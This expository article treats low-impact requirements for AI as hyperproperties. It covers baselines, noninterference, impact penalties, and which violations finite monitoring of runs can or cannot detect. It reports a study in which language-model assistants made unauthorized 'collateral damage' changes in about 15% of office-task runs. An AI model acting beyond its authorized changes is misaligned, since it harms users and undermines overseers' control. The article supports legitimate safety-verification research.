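# Low-impact requirements as hyperproperties: stating and checking limits on how far an AI's actions change the world relative to a baseline

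## What are low-impact requirements, and what is a hyperproperty?

A low-impact requirement limits how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system may change the world. The world that follows from the system's actions must stay within a stated distance of the world that would have come about otherwise, for instance if the system had done nothing. A robot that carries a box across a room meets such a requirement if the rest of the room ends up roughly as it would have been without the robot. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the subject, Naiff and Goel point out that judging an action this way requires a default world for the comparison, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do.

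A hyperproperty is a condition on the set of all possible executions of a system, rather than on each execution separately. The term comes from computer security and dates from 2008, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, set out the full theory. Most of their examples are rules about secrecy, but Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also counts robustness in engineering as a hyperproperty. A robust system stays close to its expected behavior when something disturbs it. A low-impact requirement is nearly the same, except that the AI is the disturbance and the world is the system that should stay close to its expected behavior.

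### The guaranteed-safe AI scheme

The literatures on low impact and on hyperproperties rarely overlap, but one place they do is research on guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give high assurance about a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the inputs on which it fails. The paper proposes a scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong, the proof guarantees little about the real world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research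 directions but acknowledges that such world models remain challenging to construct.

An appendix to the paper defines the components as functions. A policy π is a rule the system uses to pick its actions. A world model m maps each state of the world and each action to a set of probability distributions over what may come next. It gives a set because the modeller may be unsure of the probabilities. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates this number, ψ(π, m).

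This form turns out to be generous enough for low impact. The specification depends on the whole policy and the whole model rather than on one course of events, so its writer is free to put a second policy π₀, such as "do nothing", through the same model and compare the results:

ψ(π, m) = 1 if D(π, π₀, m) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here D is some measure of how far the two worlds differ, and ε is the largest difference the writer will accept. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing D.

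Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this idea when they write that a specification may use temporal logic with probabilities, questions about what would have happened under other circumstances, "or even hyperproperties". They add that a reward function usually cannot express such things. A reward function is the usual way to give a learning agent its goal. It assigns a number to each step, and the agent is trained to achieve a high expected total. They also warn that they use the word "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. The word has a narrower technical meaning in the theory of hyperproperties, so what they call a safety specification may not be a safety property in that sense.

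### Why limit change in general?

One way to write a safety specification is to list the harms and forbid them. This often works for a machine with a narrow job. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that engineers do it routinely for collision avoidance in robotics and in verifying medical device software. It is much harder for a system that acts in open-ended settings. Forbidding a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice, for example, would require a detailed model of what people do with advice and a definition of harm, a vague word with disputed edge cases. A proxy for harm could be easier to measure, but proxies tend to become poor measures of the real thing once a capable system optimises for them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

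An alternative on their list is a "conservative" condition, one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A general limit on change is a natural candidate. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, state the aim as avoiding side effects "without explicitly penalizing every possible disruption". Such a limit protects the vase even if nobody thought of it beforehand. The same argument applies to catastrophes, which are very large changes. A system that makes no large changes causes no catastrophes, including those its designers didn't think to rule out. Naiff and Goel describe the hope as finding a target that is easier to hit than the full range of human values. They illustrate it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of an AI that must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing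 else", a condition that low-impact requirements try to make precise.

How much this saves is open to dispute, because every action rearranges atoms and the effects spread. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI notices that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing all humans would displace far less mass. The measure therefore has to leave out changes that people do not care about, which brings back part of the problem of human values, but only part. To count the condition of the vase and ignore the position of each dust grain, one needs a list of features that matter, but not a judgment about which vases ought to be broken.

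Some tasks also require large or irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which would be forbidden by an absolute rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state, because it requires breaking eggs. They therefore prefer a penalty. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation from the default world, where β sets how heavily deviation counts against reward. The agent then has reason to break eggs for an omelette but not to break the vase for a slightly shorter path. However, a penalty can permit too much. If the deviation has an upper bound, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for any deviation, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee low impact.

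A requirement with a tolerance falls between the absolute rule and the penalty because it permits some change but firmly limits how much. It also suits the guaranteed-safe scheme, where it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely. Dalrymple and colleagues impose that condition so that the pressure to optimise can stop. Once the deviation is below the tolerance ε, the system gains nothing by reducing it further.

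### World model, policy, run and baseline

The simplest world model that contains both choice and chance is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. Each state has at least one available action, and for every available action the probabilities of the next states add up to one.

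We use one small example throughout. There are two shelves, with a vase on the left one. A gust of wind will soon come from the left or the right, with probability 1/2 each, and will break the vase if it is on that side. A robot acts before the gust and cannot foresee its direction. It can do nothing, move the vase to the right shelf, or dust the left shelf with the vase still on it. Dusting breaks the vase in one in ten of the cases where it would otherwise have survived.

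| Robot's action | Gust from the left (1/2) | Gust from the right (1/2) | Probability that the vase breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | breaks | survives | 0.5 |
| Move the vase to the right shelf | survives | breaks | 0.5 |
| Dust | breaks | breaks in one case in ten | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |

This example is an MDP with one starting state, three actions, and a few final states that record where the gust came from, where the vase stands, and whether it is intact.

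A run is one complete history of such a system, an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀a₀s₁a₁… in which every step has a probability above zero. It is also called a path, a trace or a trajectory. A history that ends can be made infinite by repeating its final state forever. If the robot dusts, there are three possible runs: the gust comes from the left and the vase breaks (probability 0.5), it comes from the right and the vase breaks anyway (0.05), or it comes from the right and the vase survives (0.45).

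A policy, called a "scheduler" in the verification literature, is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the available actions, so it may use memory and randomness. Fixing the policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every set of runs that one would ordinarily ask about has a definite probability. The table's right-hand column gives one such probability for each of three simple policies.

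The baseline is what we compare the agent's world with. Here it will usually be a policy, most often inaction. To define inaction, Krakovna and colleagues assume a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A baseline can also be a fixed state, such as the state of the world at the start, but if the world changes by itself, the agent is then blamed for changes it didn't cause. For example, if a vase breaks by itself half of the time, a robot that does nothing is blamed for a broken vase half of the time.

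A deviation measure assigns a number to the difference between the agent's world and the baseline world. A very simple measure for the vase is 0 if the vase is whole in both worlds or broken in both, and 1 otherwise. This measure ignores where the vase stands, so an owner who cares about that will want a different one. The tolerance ε is the largest deviation the requirement allows.

If the world and the policies were deterministic, these pieces would be enough to define deviation from the baseline. Each policy would produce exactly one run from the starting state, and we could compare the two runs moment by moment. But because of the gust, doing nothing has two possible runs and dusting has three. The phrase "deviation from the baseline" doesn't specify which of these runs to compare, or whether to compare individual runs at all.

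### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the non-empty set T of all infinite runs it can produce. A trace property P is the set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in T is acceptable, written T ⊆ P. "No run ever enters a forbidden state" is a trace property, and one can check it by examining each run separately. If the forbidden states are those with a broken vase, all three of the robot's options violate the property, including doing nothing, because a flat prohibition also counts damage caused by the wind.

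A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs. Each member of H is the full set of runs of an acceptable system, so a system with set of runs T satisfies H if T ∈ H. The standard example is a limit on mean response time. Suppose a system has three runs, each with a single request, and the responses take 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 seconds. The policy "in each run the mean response time is at most one second" is a trace property, and the third run violates it. The policy "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second" holds, because the mean is 0.8 seconds. If the two fast runs are removed, the mean rises to 1.8 seconds and the system violates this second policy. Whether the slow run is acceptable therefore depends on which other runs exist, so no set of acceptable runs can express the policy. By contrast, a trace property that holds for a system also holds for any subset of its runs.

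Every trace property P has a corresponding hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. The lift is the collection of all sets of runs in which every run satisfies P. Any collection of sets of runs is a hyperproperty, so every yes-or-no condition on a system, treated as a set of runs, counts as one. We therefore learn very little from calling low impact a hyperproperty. The important questions are whether it is more than the lift of a trace property and which of the better-behaved kinds of hyperproperty it belongs to, because the methods for checking it depend on the kind.

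A low-impact requirement concerns two policies, the agent's and the baseline, but a hyperproperty is a condition on a single set of runs, so the two policies must first be represented in one set. Clarkson and Schneider meet the same problem with rules about several systems at once, such as the rule that a group of programs must do the same job by different means. They merge the systems into a product, a larger system in which each state is a tuple with one state from each of the originals. For low impact, a simpler method is to add a switch to the starting state, with the positions "agent" and "baseline", and let the set contain the runs of both policies, each marked with its switch position.

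A plain set of runs records what can happen but not how often. If one looks only at the final condition of the vase, the robot's three options have the same possible outcomes, broken and whole, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.55 is lost. Clarkson and Schneider therefore write the probabilities into the states. Each state can list the probabilities of all its successors, or each position in a run can carry the probability of the next step. If the probabilities depend on the past, as they do when a policy uses memory, the states can also include the relevant history. The probability of any finite stretch of behaviour can then be calculated from the set of runs, so conditions on those probabilities become conditions on the set. Clarkson and Schneider's own example is a probabilistic form of noninterference, the secrecy rule that what an ordinary user observes must not depend on secret inputs.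 "The vase breaks with probability at most 0.52" and "the vase breaks about as often as it would have without the robot" are hyperproperties by the same construction.

### What reward functions leave out

The remark that reward functions typically cannot express hyperproperties rests partly on Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They require such a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only put the best one first, because training seldom finds the best policy in practice. Some of the tasks they examine are "modal", which means they concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". They mention avoiding side effects as another task that is natural to express in modal terms.

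Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function gives the right ranking for these tasks in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. They also prove that a suitable reward always exists for any one known environment. They give this second result little weight, because constructing the reward is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which a learning agent is supposed to do without. The result matters more in the guaranteed-safe scheme, which starts from an explicit world model, so the theorem alone is a weak reason to go beyond rewards there.

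A stronger reason comes from the way rewards treat chance, and it holds even in a single known world. Suppose that a vase, left alone, would break half of the time, and that a robot has two actions, one certain to save the vase and the other certain to break it. The requirement is that the probability of breakage stay within 0.1 of what it would have been without the robot. Saving the vase gives a probability of 0 and breaking it gives 1, so both actions fail. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them gives 0.5 and passes, though it may not deserve to be called low-impact. No reward function can rank the coin-tosser above both of the others, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for agents with several objectives, showing that a single reward can reproduce the intended ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum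 of the objectives.

Replacing rewards with a more expressive way of stating objectives can make them harder to optimise. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an agent's objective, including ordinary rewards and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions on how a run unfolds over time. They found none that was both dominant in what it could express and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

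## Why can no condition on a single run express low impact?

There is no trace property P such that a system has zero impact exactly when all its runs belong to P. Three small worlds are enough to prove this. In each, a robot either acts or stays idle, and afterwards a vase is either broken or intact.

| | Robot acts | Robot stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| World A | broken | broken |
| World B | intact | intact |
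| World C | broken | intact |

In world A the shelf collapses and the vase breaks whatever the robot does. In world B the vase stays intact whatever the robot does. The robot makes no difference in either world, so P must accept both. A system satisfies a trace property exactly when all of its runs do, so all four runs of A and B satisfy P, and so does any system made up only of those runs. World C is such a system, because its run "acts, broken" also occurs in A and its run "idle, intact" also occurs in B. But in world C the robot breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, so P accepts a system that it should reject. In symbols, T_C ⊆ T_A ∪ T_B ⊆ P.

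The step from the union to world C matters because both outcomes are possible in the union whether or not the robot acts, so one could argue that the robot has changed nothing there. That argument fails for world C, where the outcome depends on the robot's choice. The proof applies to any low-impact requirement that A and B meet and C fails, whatever its deviation measure or tolerance. This includes requirements about probabilities, because each outcome in the table is certain once the robot has chosen.

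Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* gives a shorter argument for a related security rule, observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same observable inputs to have the same observable outputs. A system with only one run satisfies the rule because there is no other run to compare it with. A trace property that expressed the rule would therefore have to accept every run on its own, and so would accept every system.

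These proofs rule out a single condition that works in every world. In world A alone, "the vase ends up broken" is a trace property that holds exactly when the impact is zero. If the world is deterministic and known, one can compute the baseline run and require the agent's run to stay close to it. But whoever writes that condition has already made the comparison with the baseline and has to repeat it for each new world. Skalse and Abate found the same pattern for reward functions. One can also store the baseline outcome in the state, so that a run becomes "acts, broken, would have survived", which is the idea behind self-composition.

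### Noninterference

Computer security has had a requirement of almost this form since 1982. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a machine with several users. Each user issues commands that change the machine's state, and each sees an output that depends on the state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let viewᵤ(w) be what user u sees after w. A group of users G does not interfere with u if, for every sequence w,

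viewᵤ(w) = viewᵤ(w without the commands of G).

The same definition can apply to a set of commands instead of a group of users. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, the set contains the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with u, nothing anyone does with them changes what u reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the machine will always report to u that F doesn't exist.

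This becomes a low-impact requirement if G contains only the AI, so that the commands to delete are the AI's actions. The view consists of the protected variables, such as the condition of the vase, and the run without the AI's commands is the inaction baseline. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it doesn't interfere with anyone outside it, because its members can see without being seen. A zero-impact AI would be an invisible user, with the world as the system. Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover systems with manual components and even entirely manual ones, so extending it from computers to a room with a vase is a fairly small step.

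However, noninterference is stricter than a low-impact requirement. It covers every possible sequence of commands, so it holds only if nothing the AI could do would affect the vase. A low-impact requirement should count only sequences in which the AI follows its policy, so the AI may have the power to break the vase as long as its policy never uses that power.

The world model has to predict how people react to the AI, and treat those reactions as part of the machine rather than as commands that stay fixed. Suppose the AI asks a neighbour to throw the vase away, and the neighbour does. If we delete the AI's request but keep the neighbour's command, the vase is gone in both cases. The AI then counts as not interfering, although a low-impact requirement ought to detect its influence.

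Goguen and Meseguer also allow exceptions, which any useful agent will need. They can limit two groups to communicating through certain commands by requiring that all other commands have no effect. They can also make the requirement conditional. In one of their examples, a user tries a command without permission, then receives permission and tries again, and only the first attempt must have no effect. A rule that a robot may move the vase only after its owner has agreed has the same form.

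### Deleting an action and doing nothing

Deleting a command shortens the sequence, while replacing it with a "do nothing" command, or no-op, keeps the length the same. The difference matters when the world advances with each action. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in small simulated worlds, one of which has a conveyor belt that moves one square after every action of the agent. Suppose a vase on such a belt breaks if it reaches the end. The baseline vase is safe if we delete all of the agent's actions, because the belt never moves, but it breaks if we replace them with no-ops. A robot that only watches therefore has zero impact by the no-op baseline but has destroyed a vase by the deletion baseline.

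Krakovna and colleagues contrast their no-op baseline with an earlier one, proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein, in which the AI was never switched on. Naiff and Goel mention an empty string as a possible no-op for a system that outputs text. Noninference, a security rule that Finkbeiner describes, also uses a kind of no-op. It replaces all secret inputs with a dummy input and requires that the public view stay the same.

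One can fix the deletion version by adding another user, "time", whose commands move the belt and remain when the AI's commands are deleted. The belt then moves the same way in both baselines. The baselines may still differ in other ways, because an AI that is switched on but silent can have effects, for instance if its operators wait for an answer.

### From equality to tolerance

Noninterference requires the two views to be equal, which is a tolerance of zero, so almost no useful agent will pass unless the view is very coarse. A graded version needs a distance between views and a limit on that distance. Research on cheating software offers a close model. In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) wanted to define what was wrong with the Volkswagen engine software that kept emissions low only under test conditions. They call a program "robustly clean" if inputs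 within κᵢ of the standard test inputs lead to outputs within κₒ of the standard outputs.

Their toy engine has a throttle that goes up to 2, but the test covers only settings up to 1. Under the honest software, emissions are half the throttle setting, so the emissions at any two settings differ by less than 1. The cheating software uses less cleaning fluid outside the test range, where emissions become half the square of the setting. They reach 2 at full throttle but never exceed 0.5 within the test range. With κₒ = 1, only the honest software is clean.

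The same definition covers low impact if the program has a parameter that switches between the agent and the baseline. The inputs are everything that happens independently of the agent, such as the wind, and κₒ is the tolerance ε. D'Argenio and colleagues note that one parameter value can serve as the reference for all the others.

D'Argenio and colleagues compare finite beginnings of runs, and require that as long as the inputs have been close so far, the outputs have been close too. If they compared whole infinite runs instead, and excused any difference in outputs when the inputs differed too much, a program could produce very different outputs on Monday and be excused because the inputs differ on Friday.

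### What it takes to show a violation

Clarkson and Schneider classify hyperproperties by the evidence that would prove a violation. An observer who runs a system finitely many times, stopping each run after finitely many steps, records a finite set M of finite runs. A system is compatible with M if every entry in M is the beginning of one of the system's runs. Those runs can continue past the point where the observer stopped, and the system can have other runs that the observer has never seen.

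A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if every violating system can produce a record that proves the violation, meaning that no system compatible with the record satisfies the hyperproperty. It is k-safety if a record with at most k entries is always enough to prove the violation. It is a liveness hyperproperty, or hyperliveness, if every record is compatible with some system that satisfies the hyperproperty, so no record can prove a violation.

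The requirement that the agent's world never be further than ε from the baseline, as long as circumstances such as the wind have been the same in both, is 2-safety. A pair of finite runs proves a violation, for example an agent run in which the vase is broken at step 3 and a baseline run with the same wind in which it is intact at step 3. Neither later events nor the discovery of further runs can undo the violation. One run would not be enough, since a 1-safety hyperproperty is just the lift of a trace property. Without the clause about circumstances, even a robot that did nothing would fail, because the vase from our running example could break in one run and survive in the other.

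Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, show that if such violations follow a regular pattern, a finite automaton can detect them by reading k runs in parallel, one step at a time, and accepting as soon as the steps read so far prove a violation. For low impact, it would read an agent run alongside a baseline run and accept when the deviation exceeds ε before the wind differs between them. A limit on the total deviation over time is also 2-safety, because the total can never decrease. A limit on the long-run average is not, because a long enough period of little deviation can bring the average back within the limit after any bad start.

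### Changes that the agent must undo

Some tasks need temporary changes, so one might require only that the world eventually return to the baseline. A robot that borrows the vase would then have to return it. A robot that never does so violates the requirement, but a finite record shows only that the vase is not back yet, and a robot that will return it tomorrow could produce the same record. If every change can be undone, no finite record can prove a violation, so the requirement is a hyperliveness property.

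If some changes are permanent, the requirement may belong to neither class. Suppose the robot smashes the vase, while in the baseline run the vase is locked away where nothing can ever break it. If the world model guarantees that both conditions are permanent, two finite runs prove the violation. Clarkson and Schneider found the same mixture in a version of noninterference that also covers whether a program ever finishes. Two runs that finish with different public results are finite evidence of a violation. But if one run finishes and the other never does, only an infinite observation reveals the violation, because at any finite point the second run might still finish with the right result. In practice, a deadline solves this, since "back to the baseline within 100 steps, and from then on" is 2-safety.

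By Clarkson and Schneider's decomposition theorem, every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. The safety part contains every system that cannot produce proof that H is violated. The liveness part contains every system in H and every system outside the safety part. For the borrowed vase, the safety part is roughly "do nothing that makes a return impossible" and the liveness part is "return it". *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) applies the theorem to a similar noninterference rule. The rule's safety part requires that attackers learn nothing from the events they see, and its liveness part requires that two runs either both make progress or both get stuck.

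A tester can hope to refute the safety part by experiment, but judging the liveness part requires an argument about the system's long-run behavior, for instance that it has entered a loop. How much the theorem helps depends on the requirement. If H is already hyperliveness, every system satisfies its safety part.

### Matching every agent run with some baseline run

In a world with chance or other uncertainty, one might require only that every agent run be within ε of some baseline run. Everything the agent brings about is then close to something that could have happened anyway. Security researchers call such rules possibilistic because they concern what is possible rather than how likely it is.

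Suppose the record contains an agent run in which the vase breaks and a thousand baseline runs in which it survives. This doesn't prove a violation, because the vase might break in a baseline run that the observer hasn't seen. The requirement is therefore hyperliveness, and Clarkson and Schneider prove the same for possibilistic information-flow rules in general. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) makes the corresponding point about programs. Noninterference starts out as a 2-safety property, but if the program can make arbitrary choices, it becomes a "for all runs there is a run" rule that is not k-safety for any k.

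The word "safety" can mislead here. "At every step the two runs are within ε" is a safety condition on the two runs once they are chosen. But *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that a rule containing such a condition can still be hyperliveness, because adding runs can repair any violation. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) uses a separate term, "temporal safety", for formulas whose inner condition is a safety property.

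In a deterministic world, there is exactly one baseline run once the circumstances are fixed, so matching some baseline run is the same as matching every one. This is why noninterference can have a formal definition that looks possibilistic and still behave like 2-safety. Clarkson and Schneider listed noninterference as hypersafety without qualification in an early version of their paper, from 2008, and added in the 2009 version that this holds only when all the machines considered are deterministic.

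One-way matching is a very weak limit on impact. In our running example, the wind breaks the vase half of the time, so a robot that smashes the vase every time passes, because the vase could have broken anyway. For programs that make arbitrary choices, D'Argenio and colleagues require matching in both directions. This rules out the robot, because none of its runs match the baseline run in which the vase survives. But a robot that smashes the vase 999 times out of 1,000 still passes. They describe their property as having "a safety nature", but in Clarkson and Schneider's sense this is true only of the deterministic version, since an unseen run can always supply a missing match.

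Watching a system run does not help much either. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves that for a large class of these "for all, there is" rules, no finite observation can permanently establish that the rule holds or that it is violated. The theorem requires that some runs cannot serve as their own match. Low-impact requirements meet this condition because each run is labeled as belonging to either the agent or the baseline. By contrast, a monitor can detect violations of a 2-safety requirement, but it can never confirm that the requirement holds, because the next run may violate it.

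Violations are easier to detect if the baseline runs come from a world model instead of observation. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) shows that a rule that is not monitorable in general can become monitorable when a generator constructs one of the runs. If a model can list every possible baseline run, a single agent run that is far from all of them proves a violation. The guaranteed-safe scheme already assumes such a model, but if the model omits the only baseline run close to the agent's, the check will report a false violation.

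### Probabilities and averages

A finite set of runs can also prove that a requirement comparing probabilities has been violated, but no fixed number of runs is always enough. Suppose the robot dusts the shelf, and the probability that the vase breaks may exceed the baseline's by at most 0.02. If each run is recorded with its probability, three runs can prove a violation. The vase breaks in two agent runs, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, and survives in one baseline run, with probability 0.5. The agent therefore breaks the vase with probability at least 0.55, and the baseline with probability at most 0.5. If the vase could break in a thousand different ways, the proof might need a thousand runs, so the requirement is hypersafety but not k-safety for any fixed k.

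Clarkson and Schneider similarly conclude that probabilistic noninterference, which requires equal probabilities, is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states. With infinitely many, a finite record may never determine the probabilities, because unseen runs could still make them equal. Their result also assumes that the probabilities are visible in the states. An observer who sees only outcomes can count how often the vase breaks, but any finite count is possible under any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the evidence is only statistical.

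A limit on mean deviation that counts runs without weighting them by probability can be met by adding enough runs with little deviation. A robot that burns down the house in one run could meet such a limit if it had enough other runs in which it did nothing. Clarkson and Schneider classify a limit on mean response time as hyperliveness for the same reason, since enough quick runs will bring down any mean. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) also classifies several limits on how much information a program leaks as hyperliveness, because extra runs with the same output lower the amount.

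## Do all impact measures compare runs in the same way?

Some published impact measures compare an agent's run with a baseline run. Others compare two moments of a single run, probabilities, or what an agent could still achieve from two states. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual approach as defining "a baseline state or trajectory" and penalizing deviations from it. The choice between a state and a trajectory affects whether the resulting requirement is a trace property.

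A world with four states is enough to show the differences. A vase can be at the edge of a shelf, in the middle of the shelf, locked in a cupboard, or broken. It starts at the edge, where the robot has four actions.

| Robot's action | Vase one step later |
|---|---|
| Wait | at the edge or broken, with probability 1/2 each, depending on the wind |
| Dust | at the edge or broken, with probability 1/2 each, because the robot lifts the vase out of the wind but drops it half of the time |
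| Move | in the middle |
| Lock away | in the cupboard |

The middle of the shelf is out of the wind. When the vase is there, the robot can leave it alone, move it back to the edge, or lock it in the cupboard. The cupboard has no key, so a vase locked inside stays there, and a broken vase stays broken. The baseline policy is to wait. The plain distance between two states is the earlier 0-or-1 measure, which depends only on whether the vase is broken.

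### Two moments of one run

In the penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, a designer can choose the baseline state s′ₜ for each time t separately from the deviation measure d(sₜ; s′ₜ), where sₜ is the actual state. The simplest baseline is the starting state s₀. With the plain distance, it gives the requirement

d(sₜ; s₀) ≤ ε at every time t.

Both states lie on the same run, so this requirement is a trace property. For any tolerance below 1, it means that the vase never breaks. A robot satisfies the requirement by moving the vase or locking it away, but violates it by waiting if the wind breaks the vase.

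This doesn't contradict the proof that no trace property expresses low impact. The proof applies only to requirements that are met in a world where the shelf collapses whatever the robot does. The starting-state requirement isn't met in that world, because the vase starts whole and ends broken.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a single-run check with no baseline. The paper tests 11 language models as assistants on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of authorized changes, and any change outside that set counts as "collateral damage", which the paper explicitly treats as a trace property. In one task, the user asks the assistant to forward an email from Alice, who has sent two with the same subject. The assistant should ask which one the user means before it sends anything. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and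 in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The check is simple because somebody has already listed the permitted changes for every task, whereas a general limit on change should make such lists unnecessary.

### Two runs

The inaction baseline is the state sₜ⁽⁰⁾ that the world would have reached by time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. This state and sₜ lie on two different runs, which may share only their starting state. If the robot locks the vase away, the deviation is 0 from the baseline run in which the vase survives the wind and 1 from the run in which it breaks. The plain distance therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a baseline run.

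Papers on impact measures often leave this choice open. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form of the agent's reward as

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t)),

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, b is the baseline and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They introduce b as a state but later define both of their inaction baselines as probability distributions over states. In a deterministic world this makes no difference. In a random world, d has a single state on one side and a distribution on the other, and the formula doesn't say how to compare them. Naiff and Goel do treat the baseline state as a random variable, and suggest taking the average distance between the features of the two states. But even that average depends on which baseline outcomes go with which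 agent outcomes.

The stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. It also lies on a second run, but this one branches off from the agent's run only at the last step. The second run comes from a mixed policy that follows the agent up to time t − 1 and then does nothing, rather than from the agent's policy or the policy of always waiting. Putting all these runs into one set requires a switch with a separate position for every moment at which the agent might stop, not just the positions "agent" and "baseline".

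Some effects are delayed. When a robot has just put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the next baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore continue both runs with inaction and compare them over all later steps, giving less weight to steps further in the future. Both continuations are hypothetical, since the agent will go on acting.

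A penalty can also compare the runs at a single moment. Naiff and Goel describe one that penalizes only growth in the distance between the runs, γ·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ), where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. In the discounted sum over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and only the distance between the two final states remains.

Work on harm uses the same logical form. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the harm rate of an action a relative to a reference action a′ as

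Pr(Y(a) − Y(a′) < 0),

where Y(a) is how well things would turn out for an individual under a. In their example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half of the cases. Switching to medication at the second point lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4.

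The harm rate depends on the joint distribution of the two outcomes, meaning how often each combination occurs. We cannot learn this distribution from data, because nobody observes the same patient under both treatments at once. In the vase world, dusting and waiting each break the vase half of the time, but the harm rate of dusting relative to waiting could be anything from 0 to 1/2. It is 0 if the robot drops only vases that the wind would have broken, and 1/2 if it drops only vases that would have survived. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation between the outcomes, and they recommend trying a range of values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also pairs outcomes in one of its definitions of harm, which is based on what a different decision would have led to in cases where a baseline decision turned out well.

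### Two probability distributions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, avoid pairing runs. They imagine that a signal has to pass through a wire to switch the AI on, and that there is a tiny chance of something blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. To describe the world, they choose a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w stands for the values of these variables in a world w, the penalty is

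R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

One impact measure, R, is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The AI maximizes U = u − μR, where u is its task utility and μ is a weight. The task utility u must have an upper bound, so that a large enough success at the task cannot outweigh an arbitrarily large impact.

If the only variable is whether the vase is whole, dusting has R = 0, because the vase breaks with probability 1/2 whether the robot dusts or waits. Moving the vase has R = 1/2, because it raises the probability that the vase stays whole from 1/2 to 1. If the variable records all four states, moving has R = 1, because the vase ends up in the middle with probability 1 if the robot moves it and probability 0 if the robot waits.

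Armstrong and Levinstein give a reason for comparing probabilities. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins by that one vote. If we compared this run with one where the voter had biscuits, we would find different winners. But nobody could have predicted how the apricots would affect the vote, so the AI hardly changed either candidate's chances, and Armstrong and Levinstein think its impact should count as low.

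Their other proposals mostly have the same form. One measures the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any utility function in a large set, given any selection of other known facts. Another measures how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on.

All of these measures use ordinary conditional probability, though a footnote mentions that a counterfactual or causal comparison may be preferable. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating incidents that involve several AI agents, does use an intervention. It replays the recorded events with one agent suppressed while the others remain free to react. The effect of agent X is

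v(X) = P(φ) − P(φ | do(X ← ⊥)),

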